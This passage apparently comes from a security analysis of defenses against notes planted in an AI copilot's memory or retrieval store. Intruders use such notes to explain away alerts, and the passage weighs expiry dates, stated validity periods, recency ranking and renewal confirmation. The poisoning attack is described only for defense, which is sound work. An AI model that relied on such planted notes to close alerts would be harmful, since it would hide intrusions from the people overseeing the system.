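Expiry dates do little against a recently planted note. Half of the intrusions Mandiant investigated lasted two weeks or less, so even a 30-day limit would leave most such notes in force throughout the intrusion. An intruder who can write the note can usually choose its expiry date too, unless the system sets a maximum.

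How the date is presented to the model also matters. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) found that dates alone had little effect on whether models relied on outdated text, whereas an explicit statement of when the text stopped applying helped large models. *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* similarly found that models used a stated period of validity without being told to. Having software withhold expired notes is safer still, because the model then doesn't have to notice the date.

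Ranking newer documents higher is a weak defense. *Stale-Document Poisoning* found that it can improve retrieval when the dates are trustworthy, but a recent date doesn't show that the content still applies. Favoring newer documents could also help an intruder, whose edit may be the most recent text about a server.

When a note expires, the alerts it explained come back, and someone will want to renew it. If renewal takes one click, they may renew a planted note along with the true ones. Renewal is more useful if the system's owner has to confirm the note's claim and the copilot shows which recent alerts the note helped to close, because the owner might then notice a note they never wrote.
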